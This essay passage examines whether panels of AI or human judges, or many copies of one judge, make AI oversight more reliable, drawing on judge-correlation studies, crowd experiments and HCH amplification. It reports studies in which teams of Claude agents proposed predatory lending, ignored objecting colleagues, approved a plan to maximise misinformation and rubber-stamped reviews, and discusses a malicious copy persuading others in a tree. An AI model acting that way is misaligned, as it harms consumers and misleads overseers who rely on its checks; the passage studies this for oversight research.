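Three of the four tasks were about understanding short texts. In MNLI, the main task, and in SNLI, the judges decided whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item in these three tasks already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two AI answers, and an answer key gave the correct choice. Kohli used 1,000 items from each task.

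To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty. Kohli then simulated each model's votes separately at those rates and took the majority.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
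| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. That number would not rise above about 2.6 however many similar models were added. The first five judges provided 90% of the independence that all nine did.

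The panel fell short of the prediction that assumes independent errors by 8 to 22 percentage points on the language tasks and by 7 on RewardBench. Some questions are hard for everybody, which alone would make errors coincide, but on MNLI this explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the questions were sorted into ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, so errors that language models share on questions people find easy count as unexplained correlation.

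Agreement within the panel was weaker evidence of correctness than it appeared. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that a user can't tell a unanimous panel that is right from one that is wrong. They calculate that twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two of them dissent in about 61%. A panel that rarely disagrees may be seeing easy questions, or its members may be making the same mistakes.

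Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies helped little, because their errors were only slightly less alike than those of models from the same company. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

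More sophisticated ways of counting the panel's votes didn't help much either. Two methods, one that infers each judge's error rate from the pattern of votes and one that gives accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap. A third, which weights judges by how their errors correlate, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three tasks and practically tied with it on MNLI. This supports scaling up one trusted source only if developers can tell in advance which source is best. Kohli could identify the best judge only by using the correct answers, which developers don't have for the questions that matter most. The best judge also changed between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench but came third on MNLI, with 68.3% accuracy. A developer who trusted it because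 of its SNLI record would have done nearly four points worse on MNLI than the panel did. The panel also beat the average judge's 67.5% on MNLI, so pooling still protected against a bad choice.

A larger study of AI judges also found strongly correlated errors, on work closer to real oversight than MNLI's unusual reading task. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correct verdicts were known, in some cases because someone had planted an error.

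They assume that each judge's vote depends on an underlying score, part of which all the judges share. If the correlation between two scores is ρ, the error rate of an endless majority vote is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Between openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. With judges who are each right 80% of the time, that leaves an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for one judge. (This ρ tends to be higher than φ for the same pair of judges, because it describes the scores behind the votes.) Asking the same model again helped even less, since its repeated answers were close to copies of one another.

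### Are people more independent than models?

Kohli also estimated that ten labels drawn from the human answers to each item were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. That is roughly twice the figure for the AI judges, but the calculation treats the labellers as interchangeable and doesn't follow the same ten people across items.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that its answer key is the majority verdict of the 100 human labellers. If 60 of them misread a sentence, their mistake goes into the key as the correct answer, and the 40 who read it properly count as wrong, as do any models that agree with them. An infinitely large panel of similar people would score 100%, because its majority would always match the key. So the figures of 4.0 to 5.8 measure how much people's disagreements with the majority coincide, but don't capture any error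 that most people share.

The same problem may exaggerate the models' errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of the labellers had chosen the panel's answer. But the answer key can't account for all of the models' shared error. The panel was still worth only two judges on RewardBench, which doesn't use the labellers' majority, and 2.7 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

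### Mistakes that a crowd makes by itself

To see errors that people share, researchers need questions with an independent answer, and sport provides plenty. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had American football fans wager more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, which are handicaps for the stronger team. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays off only if the favourite wins by more than seven.

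Simmons and colleagues used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage, so the underdog was usually the better bet. The crowd still bet on favourites more often than on underdogs, even when the fans knew that the spreads were unfair. Many fans seem to have judged who would probably win, which is much easier than judging whether the margin would be large enough. The bias grew as they gained experience over the season, apparently because of how they explained their wins and losses to themselves.

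When the fans instead estimated how many points each team would win by, their predictions were unbiased. This is encouraging for pooling, because developers can sometimes remove a shared error by changing the question. If doctors rate a four-page reply as "safe" because it sounds careful, additional doctors will probably do the same. Asking each doctor to name the most dangerous drug combination the reply allows might get a better answer. But developers have to suspect the bias before they can reword the question.

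### What happens when people see each other's answers

The football crowd needed no contact to go wrong. Contact between judges can spread knowledge, but it can also make them less independent. An identity that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use to analyse crowds shows why both can happen at once:

(group average − truth)² = average of (individual estimate − truth)² − average of (individual estimate − group average)²

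In words, the group's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates.

Suppose the true safety rating of a reply is 50, and three doctors rate it 40, 60 and 80. Their average is 60, so the group's squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is 367 and the diversity is 267. The doctors then see the average and each move halfway towards it, to 50, 60 and 70. The average individual squared error falls to 167, but diversity falls to 67, so the group's squared error is still 100. Each doctor is now at least as close to the truth as before, but the panel's average is no more accurate. The range of ratings has also narrowed, leaving the truth at its edge instead of well inside it, so somebody who consults the panel now gets a worse idea of where the truth might lie.

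Lorenz and colleagues found much the same in a laboratory in Zurich. They recruited 144 students in twelve groups of twelve and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. The students never talked to one another, but between rounds they saw the group's average, everybody's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

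When students saw other people's estimates, their answers became much less diverse and they grew more confident, but the group's error fell only slightly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers. The payments didn't reward conformity for its own sake, so most students were presumably trying to use the information.

Their first estimates, made before anyone had seen the others' answers, contained a shared error. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. The ordinary average was too high on all six, and on two of them by more than 1,300%, because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The crowd's apparent accuracy therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined its answers.

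### When discussion helps

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) suspected that the Zurich students would have done better if they could have explained their estimates. They gave undergraduates 16 similar questions, with more than 90 people in each of three conditions. In one condition, people worked alone and answered twice. In the other two, groups of eight to ten saw one another's first estimates and confidence, discussed the question for 90 seconds in an online chat, and then answered again privately. The researchers paid people for their own accuracy in one of these two conditions and for the group's accuracy in the other.

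People in both group conditions improved on 12 of the 16 questions after discussion, while people who worked alone didn't improve significantly on any. Some gains were large. On the circumference of the Earth, which is about 24,900 miles, the median error fell from over 20,000 miles to between 7,000 and 10,000.

This conflicts with the Zurich result less than it seems to, because Gürçay and colleagues measured how close individuals were to the truth, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's combined estimate. Individuals usually get closer to the truth by moving towards the middle, as the three doctors did. But some of the improvement probably came from people sharing what they knew. If one person in the chat knows roughly how big the Earth is and can say why, the others have a good reason to move towards that person's estimate.

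Whether social influence helps also depends on the group's first estimates and on who influences whom. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that neither the spread of the first estimates nor the structure of the network was enough to predict the effect, because the two interact. For example, deferring to one senior doctor may help a panel if her estimate is closer to the truth than the panel's average, and hurt it if hers is further away.

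Discussion can also shift a group's verdict in a predictable direction. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members, deciding how severely to punish companies in civil cases. When jurors used a rating scale, deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower, an effect called group polarisation. When juries awarded money, deliberation raised the amounts. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes it easier to argue persuasively for a larger award than for a smaller one. Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic.

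The study shows that a jury's verdict isn't simply an average of what its members thought beforehand. It can't show that the juries moved further from the truth, because no one knows the correct punishment. Discussion could similarly lead a panel of doctors to send far more patients to hospital than its members would have sent separately, because "What if it's a stroke?" is more persuasive in a meeting than "most headaches are harmless".

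The Delphi method is designed to let people exchange reasons with less social pressure. Everyone first answers alone. A moderator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, people revise their answers in private, and the process repeats. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi groups beat groups of people working independently in 23 studies and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five and tied in two. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior pharmacist's warning about the three drugs can count for as much as a professor's reassurance, but someone on the panel has to have noticed the danger first.

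### Finding the people who know something

Sometimes a majority vote gives the wrong answer even though a minority knows the right one. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally confident.

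Prelec and colleagues ask people to give their own answer and to predict how others will answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. If people know these rates but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital, their predictions of the share who will say yes will average between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so only 60% say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, and it is the correct answer.

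In the medical case, suppose a panel has 20 doctors and 5 pharmacists. The doctors think the three drugs are safe together and expect 5% of the panel to disagree. The pharmacists think the combination is dangerous, but they expect only 20% of the panel to agree because they know that few doctors have heard of the problem. The average prediction for "dangerous" is (20 × 5% + 5 × 20%) / 25 = 8%. The actual share is 20%, so "dangerous" wins, although four-fifths of the panel voted against it.

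Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. It also made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting on the questions where they had measured confidence. One set of questions asked art professionals to price twentieth-century works. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work at more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge repeatedly. In effect, the rule let a high price win with about a quarter of the votes instead of half.

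The rule depends on people having a fair idea of what others would say in each case. If the doctors underestimate how many colleagues believe a medical myth, the myth will be surprisingly popular and may win. People can also manipulate the result by understating how much support they expect for the answer they want, though Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honesty. If the available evidence misleads everybody, the rule selects the answer that best fits that evidence.

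Other remedies try to find better voters within the crowd. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) proposes using the people who keep their estimates after seeing everyone else's, since they may know something, though they may just be stubborn. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) analyses voters who learn from feedback how reliable they are and abstain if they aren't confident of being right more often than not. With enough feedback, this can remove weak voters and restore Condorcet's guarantee. But it needs practice questions that resemble the real one and have known answers, and it still assumes that the voters' private judgments are independent.

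Developers can also require more than a simple majority, which makes sense when sending a dangerous reply is much worse than withholding a safe one. They might demand seven approvals out of nine instead of five. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the threshold based on how bad each mistake is reduced the average loss by about 13%. Accounting for the correlations between judges removed about another 3% of the original loss. A strict threshold protects less when the judges share blind spots, since the seven who approve may all have missed the same problem.

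### What would settle the matter for AI oversight

None of these experiments shows how often most human overseers would misjudge the same piece of an advanced AI system's work. A useful test would need correct answers that don't come from a vote. Researchers could plant errors in AI-written work, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical replies, or commission an investigation far more thorough than any overseer could manage. Many qualified people would then judge each item independently, and some of them would judge it again weeks later.

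The correlation between judges' errors would give the effective number of judges, but the share of items on which most of them are wrong is more decisive, because a very large panel's error rate approaches that share. Suppose that most reviewers are wrong on the same 45 of 300 replies. A very large panel of them will then be wrong about 15% of the time. A doctor chosen for her record on *different* questions would beat that panel if she were wrong on only 30 of the replies, but the panel would be safer if she were wrong on 60. Choosing her for her record on the same 300 replies would give her the unfair advantage that the best judge had in Kohli's comparison.

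The experiment needn't be very large, since Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items. Testing several pooling methods on the same items, including Delphi and the surprisingly popular rule, would also show how often the vote was wrong even though someone on the panel knew the answer.

Choosing the test items is harder, because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. Reviewers could do well on planted errors but badly on those of a system trained for months on their approval. So the test should use work from a system trained on the approval of similar reviewers, and researchers should repeat it as training goes on. If the share of items that fool most people rises, adding reviewers will help less.

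No investigation can settle some questions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Polling more of them would have confirmed the mistake, and it took an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 to correct it. If overseers wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe, a company could deploy it before anyone finds the error, and researchers may not get a chance to correct it. Researchers would have to estimate the overseers' shared errors on questions they can check, then judge how well that estimate applies to questions they can't.

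## What happens to one person's errors when that person is copied?

If developers copy one doctor instead of recruiting a panel, every copy shares her personal errors. How much this matters depends on how far she differs from other doctors and whether she differs in the same way every time.

### How much professionals differ from one another

Organisations can measure such differences with a noise audit, in which many professionals separately judge the same cases. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) collects the results of several. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, underwriters at one insurance company differed by a median of 55% when they priced the same policy, and claims adjusters by 43%. Executives had expected about 10%. A 55% difference means that the gap between two prices is 55% of their average, as when one underwriter asks for $7,250 and another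 asks for $12,750.

In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of criminal judges whose average sentence was seven years. Two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. Nobody knows the correct sentence, but if there is one, at least one judge in a pair that far apart must be off by 1.75 years or more.

The book separates a judge's general severity (level noise) from their reactions to particular cases (pattern noise). A faithful copy of the judge has both. Developers can correct general severity fairly easily by comparing the judge's average with other people's and adjusting for the difference. This doesn't correct reactions to particular cases, which may well be the larger problem. In HealthBench, differences in doctors' general severity explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts.

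If developers copied the most respected member of a panel, every copy could share that person's tendency to judge differently from other experts. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight expert pathologists diagnosed 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them. They disagreed most about non-invasive melanoma, an early stage of this skin cancer, which one expert diagnosed in 4.7% of the lesions (about 37) and another in 18.6% (about 147).

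The expert with the lowest figure was also the most experienced, and diagnosed *invasive* melanoma more often than anyone else. The researchers asked this person to decide the 72 cases on which the panel had no majority. A developer looking for one pathologist to copy would probably have chosen the same person, and every copy would have shared some of the panel's most unusual habits. We can't tell from the study whether those habits were right, because the researchers used the panel's own verdicts as the truth.

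### How much people differ from themselves

Professionals also contradict their own earlier judgments. Collins, who writes about behavioural science, reports that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, their ratings correlated at 0.63. (A *Harvard Business Review* article that Kahneman co-wrote gives 0.61, but Collins thinks it misquotes the original study.) When software developers estimated the same project twice, their estimates differed by a median of 71%.

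Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, used 240 skin biopsies and sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from least to most serious. When pathologists looked again at a case they had put in the second class, they chose that class again only 35.2% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the third class and 63.2% for the fourth. Different pathologists agreed with each other even less often.

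Copying is good at removing this kind of inconsistency. Suppose that r is the correlation between two readings by one pathologist, and that the chance part of each reading is independent. If she reads each slide m times and averages the results, the correlation between two such averages is

m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

With r = 0.63, this gives 0.77 for two readings and 0.94 for ten. The average of ten copies would therefore be much more consistent than the pathologist herself.

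But consistent diagnoses can still be wrong. In the second class of biopsies, pathologists matched the diagnosis of an experienced reference panel only 25% of the time. If a pathologist usually puts a certain kind of mole in the wrong class, a vote among her copies will put it there almost every time.

### Asking the same person again

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and averaging helped more if the person waited three weeks before guessing again.

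The Dutch casino competitions let us compare averaging one person's two guesses with averaging two people's guesses. In 2013, players' first guesses had a mean squared error of 3.12 (on a logarithmic scale), their second guesses had 2.73, and the average of the two had 2.47. Averaging two different players' first guesses would have roughly halved the first-guess error, to about 1.6, because the error that players shared was small that year.

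The limit on repetition follows from the error formulas. One person's unlimited answers are as accurate as single answers from n people when

n = 1 + σ_e²/σ_s²

One person's unlimited answers are worth more than one answer each from two people only if occasion errors vary more than personal errors. In the casino data, occasion errors varied about half as much as personal errors, so one person's unlimited answers were worth one answer each from about 1.5 people.

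Waiting between guesses helps because people partly forget what they were thinking. Van Dolder and van den Assem found that averaging a player's two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% if the player entered them at the same time, and by about 30% if more than five weeks passed between them. With the longer gap, the correlation between the guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5, and they were more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth. But players chose their own timing, and a preregistered attempt to replicate the benefit of waiting had failed.

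Copies of a doctor that start from the same memories at the same moment are probably more like the guesses entered together. Developers could try to make the copies less alike. Earlier experiments found that a second guess adds more when people base it on different knowledge or assumptions. For example, one copy could assume that the first answer was wrong and look for the reason. This might uncover something the doctor knows but didn't think of, though it can't supply a fact she never learned.

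Hospitals often ask a second person to check a diagnosis. One hospital in a study by Haggenmüller and colleagues required two people to confirm every melanoma diagnosis, and its diagnoses differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases. At the other hospitals with enough cases to compare, 17.5% to 19.3% differed. The two-person rule can't be credited with the whole difference, because that hospital also used extra laboratory tests and often examined lesions with a special microscope before surgery.

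### Training a model on one person's ratings

Developers would copy the doctor by training a model on a record of her judgments, which contains her habits as well as her knowledge. She once missed a diagnosis in a farmer and now refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, so she always gives high ratings to replies that do the same. A model trained only on those ratings has no evidence that this is her quirk rather than good medicine.

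Models can learn such individual habits. The jury model, for example, predicted people's ratings of social media comments much better when it could learn about each rater as well as their demographic group. A model trained against a single judge can also learn habits of that judge that nobody intended to teach it. In the debate experiments on mathematics, the AI critic quickly learned that the judge model favoured long criticisms.

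Collecting more ratings from the same doctor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose developers collect 10,000 ratings of one kind of reply, the model learns the average rating for that kind, and each rater's habit applies to all of them. With the same numbers as before (b = 2, σ_s = 3 and σ_e = 3), the expected squared error is:

- one doctor giving all 10,000 ratings: 4 + 9 + 9/10,000 ≈ 13.0
- 25 doctors giving 400 each: 4 + 9/25 + 9/10,000 ≈ 4.4

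Occasion errors have practically disappeared in both cases. The difference comes entirely from personal errors.

The benefit of pooling depends on how many people rate each kind of reply. If developers hire 25 doctors but send every heart question to the only cardiologist, the model still learns that one doctor's habits on heart questions. Dividing ratings by specialty makes good use of expertise, but it can leave each topic to one person's judgment.

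### How errors add up in a tree

Amplification also gives copies different parts of a problem, and this creates more places for something to go wrong. Suppose the doctor asks ten copies for help, each of those asks ten more, and each of those asks another ten. The tree then makes

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls

If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance that the whole tree is free of errors is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 33%. That chance is nearly zero at an error rate of 1% and about 89% at 0.01%. Christiano's imagined ten-level tree, with 1.1 billion copies, would need an error rate of about one in ten billion to have a 90% chance of being free of errors.

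Many errors don't affect the final answer. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies at the bottom reads one patient's record. If the doctor wants to know what share of patients had kidney damage, a misread record changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point. But if she wants to know whether *any* patient died after taking the three drugs together, one missed record can change the answer from yes to no.

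The copies higher up may also notice mistakes. Let c be the share of wrong answers that a copy catches and corrects when it reads its helpers' work. An error three levels down has to get past three copies, so it reaches the top with probability (1 − c)³. There are 10^d copies at level d, which means that the expected number of errors reaching the top is

0.001 × [1 + 10(1 − c) + 10²(1 − c)² + 10³(1 − c)³]

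| Errors each copy catches | Expected errors reaching the top | Trees in which none does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.16 | 86% |
| 80% | 0.015 | 98.5% |
| 90% | 0.004 | 99.6% |

Each extra level contributes 10(1 − c) times as many errors as the level above it. If copies catch less than 90% of errors (c < 0.9), each new level adds more errors than the one before it, so the deepest level contributes the most. With three helpers per copy instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 67%.

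These figures assume that copies catch errors independently. This is plausible for a slip, such as reading 30 mg as 300 mg, because the next copy can reread the number. It's much less plausible for a personal error. If the doctor wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe with ramipril and furosemide, the copy that checks the answer believes it too, so c is close to zero.

Personal errors also occur in groups, so the one-third figure is misleading for them. If all 1,111 calls depend on one belief, and 0.1% of the doctor's beliefs are wrong, then 99.9% of trees contain no error, but in the rest every call is wrong and no copy can notice. The calls in a real tree would cover many different subjects, so the tree would fall somewhere between these extremes.

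Training in rounds, as Christiano and colleagues proposed, creates a similar problem, because each new model's training data includes some of its predecessor's mistakes. One suggested alternative is a single very large amplification step, which prevents errors from building up from round to round. But developers need enough good imitations to run that step, or a reliable way to approximate its result.

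### Making the copies more reliable

Christiano recognised in 2016 that combining many fallible copies would make the whole system less reliable, and proposed what he called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then approves every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

In the simplest case, where the copies vote on one correct answer and a wrong majority needs two independent mistakes, an error rate of ε becomes

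3ε² − 2ε³

An error rate of 0.1% falls to about 0.0003%. Using three copies for every call in the tree above would triple the number of calls to 3,333 and raise the share of trees with no wrong majority votes from 33% to 99.7%.

Christiano was mainly concerned with a copy that occasionally acts against the person's interests. He listed several reasons why such errors are harder to correct than those of an ordinary computer. One is that many questions have more than one good answer. He imagined a copy that picks at random from 100 answers, 99 of them good and one bad. If copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, they can't single out the bad one, and the error rate stays at 1%.

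Long tasks are harder still. Three copies of the doctor might each have a sensible treatment plan, but once they adopt the first step of one plan, only the copy that made that plan knows how to continue. If that copy later goes wrong, the other two can't take over. The copies would need to write a shared plan that any of them could follow.

The procedure also requires the copies to be about equally capable. If one of the three is both malicious and much more intelligent than the others, it may persuade them to accept something harmful. And criticising each other leaves the copies less time for the patient.

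Christiano hoped to alternate between making the tree more capable and making it more reliable. If each expansion of the tree makes failures ten times as common, and each round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer, then one round of voting offsets the failures added by two expansions. The process makes progress if the two expansions add more capability than the vote removes. He thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some method would meet this condition.

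Voting still makes a wrong answer more likely on questions the doctor usually gets wrong. Christiano treated making such questions harder to find as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. Solving it matters most if somebody is deliberately looking for those questions.

### Would copies of one person work well together?

One critic objected that these proposals amount to building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

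Defenders of HCH reply that human bureaucracies fail largely because their members want different things. Employees exaggerate their contributions and hide their mistakes, whereas copies of one doctor have no reason to compete for a promotion. Sceptics think passing on information is hard even among people with the same aims. One described housemates who spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what everybody could do. They then agreed to pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped. They had trusted one another from the start, but they hadn't known how much each activity was worth to the others.

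HCH could use its enormous number of copies to work such things out, with perhaps 99% of them checking and organising the work of the other 1%. But those copies have the same blind spots, and designing a reliable system of checks might be as hard as the alignment problem the copies are meant to solve. People also tend to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and their copies would do the same. An answer that leaves out this evidence may sound more convincing, so copies may pass it further up the tree.

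The research organisation Ought ran early trials of an approach called factored cognition, in which people tried to solve a problem together, though each saw only part of it and worked on it briefly. More recent experiments give the parts to AI agents, which can be many copies of the same system.

### Teams built from one AI model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents that all ran on the same model. This is close to copying one judge, except that each agent had an assigned role, such as project manager or cost analyst.

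In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten, agents gave consulting advice in situations that had led to action by US federal agencies, such as a bank's attempt to make larger profits from consumer loans. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

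With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the bank example, according to a blog post about the study by Shen and colleagues, the single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

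A single agent could also get a high ethics score by refusing the task, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference between single agents and teams. On a task about painkiller sales, for example, single agents that made a proposal averaged 5.16 out of 7 for ethics, and teams averaged 3.42. An AI grader gave the main ethics scores. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

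Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their part without asking what it was for. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

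The same thing could happen in a tree of doctors. A copy asked how many patients would accept a cheaper painkiller may never learn that the hospital wants to give it to people with kidney disease. HCH has some protection, because a copy can't drop an objector from an email list, and the doctor at the top makes the final decision. But she sees only summaries, and a copy halfway up may leave out a warning that seems irrelevant to its small question. The doctor could pass the purpose of the work down with every question, but this would make the messages longer.

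Better training closed most of the gap on some tasks. The table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

On the news task, both the single agent and the team behaved better with the newer model, but the gap between them stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for sending emails.

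So dividing the work doesn't have to make behaviour worse, but a developer couldn't have learned from tests of one agent which tasks would be affected. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. The arrangement of the team made little difference, and the number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

### When the number of copies changes the answer

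Copies that talk to each other can also develop a preference that none of them had alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a simple game. All the agents in a group run on the same model. In each round, two agents picked at random each choose one of two words, such as "short" or "tall". Each gains 100 points if they choose the same word and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their own last five rounds, and they are never asked to agree as a whole group.

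The groups nearly always settled on one word anyway. Sometimes the group strengthened the agents' original preference. Sometimes it reliably favoured one word even though the individual agents had no preference. And sometimes it settled on the word that individual agents had initially liked less.

The last result is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it reacts to other agents. Suppose agents choose "short" 60% of the time when they have no memories, but choose "tall" 70% of the time after seeing both words equally often. A large group would probably settle on "tall", even though a test of one new agent would show a preference for "short".

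Larger groups produced more predictable results. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72.0% of the time, groups of 100 did so 98.1% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always did. A few early choices can decide the outcome by luck in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and the outcome depends on the agents' consistent way of reacting to each other. Averaging removes random variation in the copies' behaviour and leaves their systematic tendencies, as it does when one person answers repeatedly, but here those tendencies may not show up in a copy working alone.

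The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When agents running Meta's Llama chose between "straight" and "gay", individuals preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A developer who tested five copies and then deployed fifty could have seen the preference reverse.

Flint and colleagues point out that this effect isn't misalignment with human values. Neither word is the right answer, and the agents gain points only by matching each other. In HCH, a copy answers questions from the copy above and has no reason to match its neighbours, so the effect may be much weaker or absent. It matters more for Christiano's voting procedure, in which copies discuss their proposals and must reach a consensus. If agreement becomes a goal in itself, developers will have to test the group at the size they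 plan to use.

### How closely an AI agent resembles a copied person

None of the agents in these two experiments was imitating a particular human. Opus 4.1's behaviour in the consulting tasks reflected its own training, including a tendency to be helpful in whatever role it had. A copy of an experienced doctor might have objected more stubbornly, or might have behaved much like the agents. Shen and colleagues compare their teams to human organisations, in which people often assume that somebody else is responsible for ethics.

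AI agents are in some ways a good substitute for the copies in HCH, because they start with identical dispositions, work for a short time and know only what they are given. Their occasion errors are probably smaller than a person's, since repeated answers from one model are often nearly identical. Voting among them would therefore remove even less error than voting among copies of a doctor.

The experiments are better evidence about what happens when identical workers share a job than about how faithfully a model can imitate someone. To test imitation, researchers could have one doctor judge several hundred cases twice, some weeks apart, and train a model on her judgments of some of the cases. They could then check whether the model makes that doctor's mistakes on the remaining cases rather than an average doctor's.

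Researchers would judge the imitation against the doctor's own consistency. If her two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.63, as the pathologists' did, an imitation that varies as much as she does should also have a correlation of about 0.63 with either set. One that predicts her average judgment perfectly could reach √0.63, or about 0.79. Researchers would also need to test the imitation on questions unlike the ones in the record, because in a deep tree the model would have to answer many questions that nobody has ever asked the doctor.

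## Can conflicting values be combined without bad results?

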